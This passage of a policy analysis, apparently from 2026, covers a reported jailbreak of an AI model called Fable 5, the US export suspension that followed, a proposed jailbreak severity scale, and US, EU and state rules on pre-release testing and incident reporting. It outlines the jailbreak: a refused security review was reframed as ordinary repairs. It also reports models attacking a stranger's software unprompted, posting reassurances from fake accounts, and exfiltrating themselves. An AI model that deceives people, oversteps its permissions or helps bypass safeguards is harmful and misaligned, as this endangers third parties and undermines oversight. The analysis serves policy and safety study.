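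### How the warning reached the government

The rest of the story depends on unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

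According to Axios, the warning was more deliberate. Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning.

Officials may have had a second reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. But *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign Mythos user with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

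Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied that this was connected to the export order. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order.

### What the jailbreak unlocked

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request, and Willison (2026) summarises her description of it. The researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of open-source code with catalogued flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused, but complied when they presented the same work as ordinary repairs. They then used a manual process with several steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

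Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" in a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison also quotes. She said Anthropic was not paying her, but she had signed the open letter against the controls.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the findings as a small number of minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to see whether Fable 5's abilities were unusual. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable 5.

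This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little or no uplift, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Every model finds easy flaws, so finding them doesn't show how much ability the jailbreak unlocks. A better test would use the same jailbreak on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no such ability, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

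### The case for acting first

Officials did not have this comparison on 12 June. They had a warning from a company with the expertise to judge, about a model whose developer had said the underlying abilities were too dangerous for general release. Attackers could use a serious jailbreak within hours, and anyone who had obtained a working exploit would keep it after the repair. A short suspension over a trivial jailbreak would cause customers some inconvenience. Anthropic was offering reassurance, but a recall would also hurt Anthropic more than anyone else.

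There were other reasons to doubt Fable's safeguards. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the model's documentation that UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. The simplest argument for the order, given in Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026), is that if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5, it should face the same restrictions as Mythos 5.

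These arguments justify a pause of a few days better than one of 18. The government had its own testers, who could have tried the technique on several models and on harder code. In response to the complaint that the government had singled out Anthropic, one official told Axios that other companies' models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. But that was a judgement about the underlying model's ability, and the jailbreak mattered only if it gave users access to that ability. Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious, but he assumed that the researchers had unlocked the weapon and not one routine function.

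### A remedy for a different problem

The finding about Fable 5 was that someone could get past a safeguard. The feared harm was uplift for foreign attackers, and the remedy was to limit foreign access. This reasoning can be sound, because a jailbreak that unlocks a powerful attack tool is a good reason to restrict who can use it. But there was no public measurement of the uplift. The stated fear also needed more evidence than most, because military intelligence services are already highly capable.

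The order was a poor remedy for the bypass because restricting foreigners' access doesn't stop domestic criminals. Those criminals lost access to Fable 5 only because the order was impractical to follow as written. A filter, the usual remedy for a jailbreak, eventually fixed the bypass. To that extent, the order conflated the model's defences with its abilities, because officials used a finding about its defences to restrict foreigners' access to its abilities.

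Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic relied mainly on its choice of customers to prevent misuse, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was not evidence that Mythos 5 had become easier to misuse. If officials really suspected that a China-linked group had access, an export control at least addressed the right problem. That suspicion may explain why the order covered both models. In his announcement on 30 June, Lutnick said that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks" of both. The passage quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* does not mention a jailbreak.

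Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. Export control experts told Reuters that customers use these models remotely without receiving a copy, and that the regulations don't control remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that such controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints.

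### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's defence depended on Fable 5's safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. The company sorts jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach:

- A minor jailbreak unlocks something inside the margin, or at worst something ambiguous. The filter has failed, but the answer is very unlikely to help an attacker.
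- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets through the margin and unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually considers these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do only one thing.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic called the Amazon finding "narrow" on 12 June and put it in the minor category on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had confirmed that other models could do the same work.

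The categories combine how harmful the unlocked behaviour is with how much of it there is, so jailbreaks in the middle category vary widely in severity. A jailbreak that reliably got a model to find unknown flaws in one widely used browser would be narrow, but it could do more damage than one that unlocked a wide range of beginner hacking advice.

The margin also makes the number of reported jailbreaks misleading. Suppose a developer widens the margin so that the filter blocks twice as many harmless requests. Testers would have more refusals to get around and would probably report more jailbreaks, even though dangerous requests would be harder to get past the filter. An official who treated every bypass as a security failure would penalise the developer for being careful.

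A wide margin also hinders legitimate work. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs, because the bugs remain for attackers to find.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four axes and is modelled on the CVSS scores for software flaws.

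| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts | Nothing that other tools or models can't already do |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | Many | A single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Works on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
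| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it |

The first axis concerns hacking skill and the third concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because an attacker still needs an expert's judgement to pick out the useful answers.

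The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, with CJS-1 being low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

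Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes much worse when combined with another known problem, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell logging flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain would be high, so the assessor would go on to the other axes. Breadth would be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, and that could lower the total. But the assessor could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

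If someone uses the same jailbreak today, the capability gain is zero and the assessor stops at CJS-0, even if the prompt is public and works every time.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic's comparison would put the results in Amazon's report at or near CJS-0. The assessor would still have to decide whether to score those results or everything the technique could unlock.

### What the scale joins and what it leaves out

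The scale measures how much a weakness in a model's safeguards helps someone attack other people's systems, a connection that was missing in June. A high score would have supported restrictions on access, while a score of zero would have meant that Anthropic only needed to adjust a filter.

The arithmetic is less convincing, because adding the scores lets convenience make up for a lack of danger. If each axis runs from 0 to 4, a secret, difficult jailbreak that gives experts a major new ability against one target scores 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, while a well-known trick that gives novices slight help with many tasks scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. The assessor's power to raise a level only partly corrects this, because the assessor can't lower the level of the well-known trick.

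Like any uplift measure, the scale also has a moving baseline. If several companies' models offer the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one of them scores zero. GPT-5.5 could match the results in Amazon's report, which was a good reason not to single out Fable 5, but that didn't make those abilities harmless.

The scale also covers only some attacks on a model. It has no category for stolen weights, and it doesn't suit the hidden instruction that made the payments company's assistant leak code, because that attacker wanted the company's data and gained no new hacking skill. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the four axes leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

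The scale scores only jailbreaks, so it does not cover untrustworthy models. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in UK AISI's tests about four weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. The scale could not score this attack because nobody had jailbroken the model. A rival system, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from the software security group OWASP, includes misaligned agents, but it is also unfinished, at version 0.8.

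### Who does the grading

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model can influence the result by choosing which alternative tools to compare the model with. Stronger alternatives make the measured capability gain smaller. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will lack credibility, and would prefer an industry body such as OWASP to run it. Its author also has an interest in the outcome, as a founding member of OWASP's scoring project.

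CNAS had proposed a government process a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate the danger. Three of the proposal's four criteria resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale, since a serious attack usually takes many steps.

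Government graders would have struggled to look impartial in June, when Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon. But they could at least have compared models from several companies with no product of their own to protect. Naming the comparison models and publishing the test conditions would let outsiders check a score, whoever produced it.

Anthropic still calls its scale an early draft. Its partners on the scale include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that led to the suspension.

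## Rules on testing before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government tests of powerful new models. A test before release can examine how well a model resists attack, how much it would help an attacker, or how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. One or two definitions often determine which of these a rule requires.

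### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Two of its definitions are still useful examples of how a rule can combine the three meanings.

The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" and risks from misuse. Unforeseen behaviour suggests that the model is untrustworthy, and misuse suggests that it is a tool for attacks. A harmful output could come from a jailbreak or from a model that nobody had manipulated. This is bundling, because the order deliberately uses one term for several problems.

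The definition adds that red teams usually adopt adversarial methods. Those methods are suited to finding jailbreaks, but the payments company's assistant removed a password check in response to a harmless request. A developer could have attacked the assistant for months and called the work red-teaming under the order without ever testing it on an ordinary task. The definition didn't require developers to confuse these two kinds of vulnerability, but it made the confusion easier.

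The second definition covers a "dual-use foundation model", a general model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. The order gives three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws
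- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The first two describe attack tools. The third is ambiguous, since it could mean a model that deceives its overseers or a person who uses a model to deceive theirs. Either way, it concerns what a model can do. A model may be able to deceive but rarely inclined to, so a test for this example would not test alignment.

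The order's definition of a dual-use model also bundles several dangers together, but more carefully. It keeps the dangers separate, and any one of them is enough for a model to qualify. A model counts as dual-use even if the developer has added safeguards, so the definition separates the model's abilities from its defences. Officials and Anthropic might have argued less in June 2026 if they had kept to that distinction.

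Developers of these models had to send the government their red-team results and, separately, describe how they protected the weights from theft.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much narrower. Its tests apply to a "covered frontier model", a term it doesn't define. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify using a classified benchmark of their "advanced cyber capabilities", so no other kind of danger counts towards the threshold.

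| Part of the order | What it provides | Meaning it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | A policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft | Target, though no test follows from it |
| Section 2(c) | Stronger defences for civilian agencies, and better tools for bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks | Attack tool |
| Section 2(d) | A clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Attack tool |
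| Section 3(a) | The classified cyber benchmark and threshold | Attack tool |
| Section 3(b) | Voluntary government access before release, and early access for "trusted partners" | Attack tool, with some protection against theft while officials have the model |
| Section 4 | Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attack tool |

Almost everything in the order therefore concerns the model as an attack tool, and its measures suit that concern. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, it makes sense to warn the government, give defenders a head start and repair the software that attackers would target. The order doesn't conflate the meanings, because it never uses a finding of one kind to trigger a remedy for another, but it leaves out most of one meaning and all of another.

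Leaving out jailbreaks is easier to defend, because capability tests normally ignore safeguards. But officials also need to know how easily the public could reach the dangerous ability, and the order has no provision for measuring that. Two models with the same score would get the same treatment even if one took minutes to jailbreak and the other took months.

The order does not address misalignment. A cyber test may still reveal it by accident, as UK AISI's did in July when Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project. But the order does not require anyone to look for such conduct, and finding it would not make a model "covered". Section 4 has a similar gap because it is aimed at people who use AI to commit crimes. The main US hacking statute generally requires a person to act knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to show when a model breaks in without being asked to.

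A companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, fills part of the gap. Trump signed it three days later, and it deals with the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, it covers protecting models from Chinese distillation, and so treats the model as a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a requirement that systems the agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which addresses untrustworthy models. But this requirement protects the agencies' own work, not the public. The memorandum also bars vendors from disabling systems that the military depends on, which could make it harder for a developer to withdraw a model after discovering a serious fault in it.

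The research service's briefing for members of Congress also shows how easily a summary can merge the meanings. It describes the clearinghouse as a place to centralise information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", whereas the order refers only to software vulnerabilities. A member could conclude that the clearinghouse collects jailbreaks. The briefing also describes a shift from AI safety to AI security, and gives protecting AI from cyberattacks as an example of security. The order's benchmark instead measures how well AI can carry out cyberattacks.

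### Thirty days before what

A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public release may come later, and the order sets no minimum wait before it. If a developer planned to give a group of banks access on 1 October, officials could start testing on 1 September, or on 30 September if the developer offered only one day.

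*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and welcomes the cut because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle. A source told Axios that David Sacks secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others pushed for a mandatory scheme (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

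Thirty days is enough to test a model on a simulated network, but trials with people and searches for universal jailbreaks have taken months. The deadline therefore suits the kind of test the order already emphasises, and adding the other two would probably require more time or earlier access.

The review also depends on a planned release. Developers may ask about a model still under development, but the 30 days are counted back from the date when partners are due to get it. Models that developers keep for their own staff, such as the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, have no such date.

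### The clearinghouse

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, began work on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a joint effort by the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department, with open-source groups and infrastructure companies that the government didn't name. It pools reports of software flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs, but cannot order a company to fix anything. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive reports or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes.

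Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help deciding what to patch first. Project Glasswing showed that maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, so a body that only found more flaws would add to the backlog.

Gold Eagle fits the case of the criminal who attacked the shipping lines, because the shipping program has a maintainer who can release a patch. It has no obvious role in the cases of the jailbreak and the missing password check, except for the hole left in the login page. If Gold Eagle is the federal clearinghouse to which Carnegie Mellon University expects FLARE-AI to send reports, many of those reports will be outside its remit under the order.

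### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of models' offensive abilities, which matches the order. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

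The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies outside the process did not know what it contained, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing the tasks could spoil the test, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who may take part. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

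The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could see it. By then Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force did not include CISA, although CISA has a part in most of the security work that the June order started.

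Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank that employs Conner, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that later events made this provision meaningless. Two weeks after the government forced Fable 5 offline, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because it had just seen a rival lose its product. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly confirmed the request and called it bad news.

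The GPT-5.6 case also shows why the omission matters. News of the approval came on 8 July, and within a week agents running GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's cyber filters had taken part in the Hugging Face breach. A cyber benchmark measures whether a model can break into a company, but it doesn't measure whether the model would do so without being told to, which is what mattered in the breach.

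### Proposals to strengthen the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, because nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* makes a related complaint by comparison with regulators of medicines and cars, who work from published criteria and leave records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

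The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that a regional power company, for example, could see whether it qualified.

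The first proposal would improve the checking, though less than it may seem, because the Defense Department would be choosing the checkers for the NSA, its own agency. The second would cost little and reveal no secrets. Both would make the existing test more reliable, but neither would add a new one, so an independent assessor could confirm that a model had crossed the cyber threshold and still have no reason to examine whether it deceives its users.

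### The European Union's wider duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is binding and covers all three meanings. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold measures the size of the training run, so a model can qualify without any evidence that it is good at hacking.

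Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The duty to protect the model treats it as a target of attack. The Act's preamble connects that duty with preventing theft and leaks and with stopping people from getting around safety measures. It therefore groups stolen weights with jailbreaks, though the two need different defences.

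Article 55 names only one kind of test, adversarial testing. As with the 2023 US order, a developer could be tempted to treat an attack exercise as a complete evaluation. The separate duty to assess systemic risks makes that harder to justify, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) makes it harder still. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

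The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence involves using the model as an attack tool. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, which is an extreme case of an untrustworthy model. The Code treats attacks on the model as something that can make these four risks worse, so it does not list them as a separate risk. It divides the sources of risk into three groups, which closely match the three meanings.

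| Source of risk in the Code | Example | Corresponding meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Skill at cyberattacks | Attack tool |
| Propensities, or what the model tends to do | Acting against what people intended | Untrustworthy model |
| Affordances and other circumstances | How easily someone can remove the safeguards or steal the weights | Target |

The Code handles bundling well because its single assessment covers everything but still requires a developer to find separate evidence for what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well it is protected. The Code also has separate commitments on securing the weights and sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

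It mainly omits smaller harms. When a hidden instruction made the coding assistant leak the payments company's code, the leak harmed one company, which is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The missing password check falls well short of a loss of control. Article 55 may also not cover a research model that never leaves the developer. It mentions risks from a model's development, but its duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market.

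### Two US documents that draw clearer lines

In January 2026 CAISI published a request for information on securing AI agents, asking companies and researchers what threats they saw and how to measure them. It set aside ordinary software flaws and described three sources of danger specific to agents. An agent may read hostile material, as in a prompt injection. The model inside it may already be compromised, for example by poisoned training data. Or the model may damage security without any hostile input, for example by satisfying its instructions literally but in a way nobody wanted.

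The first two categories cover the model as a target, and the third covers the model as untrustworthy. The hidden instruction and the password check would therefore go in different categories, whereas the FLARE-AI form's opening questions don't separate them. CAISI left out the criminal who uses an agent against someone else, but that omission is harmless because the request was about protecting the people who deploy agents.

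NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile complements this. Its focus areas separate AI as a target from AI as an attack tool, but leave out the untrustworthy model. The profile applies each goal in NIST's general cybersecurity framework to each focus area. For example, when planning for incidents, a company securing its own agent would plan how to cut it off if it were hijacked, while a company facing AI-enabled attackers would plan for break-ins that happen faster than its staff can respond.

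Neither document requires anyone to test a model before release, but the drafters of the June order could have taken most of the categories they needed from the two together. The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked about this, a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer.

### Amodei's outline and Sacks's objection

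In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a much stricter law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

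Congress could define the risk assessments and outside tests to cover any of the three meanings. If it borrowed the June order's threshold, the law would require a cyber test but not a test for misalignment. The other measures are better suited to untrustworthy models. Evaluators inside a company could examine models the company never plans to release, and could have asked why OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes in May. The waiting period would give them time to look for sabotage before a model could affect its successor. It would do little about criminals, because they have no access to a model at that stage unless they steal it.

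David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't, and their models would compete. It applies best to fixed costs such as mandatory assessments, which Congress could limit by exempting developers of weaker models. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Even if Sacks is right about who would gain from the tests, Congress would still have to decide which of the three dangers to test for.

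## Rules on reporting incidents

Tests before release will miss some failures, so California, New York, Illinois and the EU also require developers to report certain incidents. Deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but they apply only to events that meet each law's definition of an incident.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

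| Kind of incident | Harm required | Meaning it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights | Death or bodily injury | Target |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Attack tool or untrustworthy model |
| "Loss of control" of the model | Death or bodily injury | Untrustworthy model |
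| The model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Untrustworthy model |

The rule bundles all three meanings under one heading and one deadline. It doesn't confuse them, because each kind of incident has its own conditions and the developer must explain why an incident qualifies. But its definition leaves out jailbreaks and prompt injections unless they lead to one of the listed harms.

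The law may also leave out most human-led hacking. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law has no such condition for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 chose the targets and approved the main steps, which arguably amounts to oversight. A similar attack could cost more than $1 billion without being reportable, even though the same attack by an unsupervised agent would have to be reported. The legislature may not have intended this, because its findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers.

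The law also contains a simple test of uplift, which excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too. On Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, by contrast, the score can fall to zero if a rival's model gives the same help.

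Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage. The law exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", since otherwise the developers who test most thoroughly would have the most to report. An ordinary hacking test is not designed to elicit deception, so the exemption probably would not cover deception in a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. This part of the definition also would not apply to the reassurances Mythos 5 posted from fake accounts in July 2026, because the model was deceiving strangers and not Anthropic, its developer.

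### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had a wider reporting trigger. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report events, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights, suggesting that the model could cause critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and adopts California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but its definition of an incident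 is narrower than the one its legislature first passed.

The starting point of those 72 hours also changed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo, in which they began when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. A developer could have postponed the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) adds a second starting point, when the developer learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. But "or" joins the two, so a developer could argue that it may choose the later one.

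Illinois's SB 315 avoids this argument by using only the reasonable-belief test. It has the same definition and also allows 72 hours for reporting. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, while Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both states also have California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

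From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The audit covers the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor need not check directly whether the developer reported every incident. However, the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor could still discover that staff had ignored the procedure.

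In New York and Illinois, the fine for failing to report is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but the penalty sections don't mention them.

### The EU code's deadlines

The EU's Code of Practice turns the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay into fixed deadlines that depend on the harm (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the Code).

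| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

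The reporting period starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The first report describes the events, the harm and the developer's response, but the root cause analysis can come later. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. This schedule suits AI failures because their causes can take months to establish. For example, UK AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of the July 2026 incident almost three months after it ended.

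The five-day reporting deadline applies whether a thief takes the weights or the model copies itself out. The Code calls either event "(self-)exfiltration", a term that also covers unauthorised access to the weights when nobody takes a copy. Grouping the two is reasonable because the first sign of either may be the same large outbound transfer, which the developer has to stop before finding out whether a thief or the model started it. The later remedies differ, since better security won't change a model's tendency to copy itself.

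There is some legal doubt about whether the theft of model weights counts as a serious incident if it has not yet hurt anyone. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, the Act's definitions take priority if the two conflict. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A developer could therefore argue that such a theft is not a serious incident, although the Code names it explicitly and stolen weights can be valuable property.

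Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. Companies that expect their reports to lead to lawsuits have a reason not to investigate incidents too closely.

### When a vulnerability is "actively exploited"

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware in general. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report "actively exploited vulnerabilities" and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the timetable:

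1. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem.
2. A full notification is due within 72 hours.
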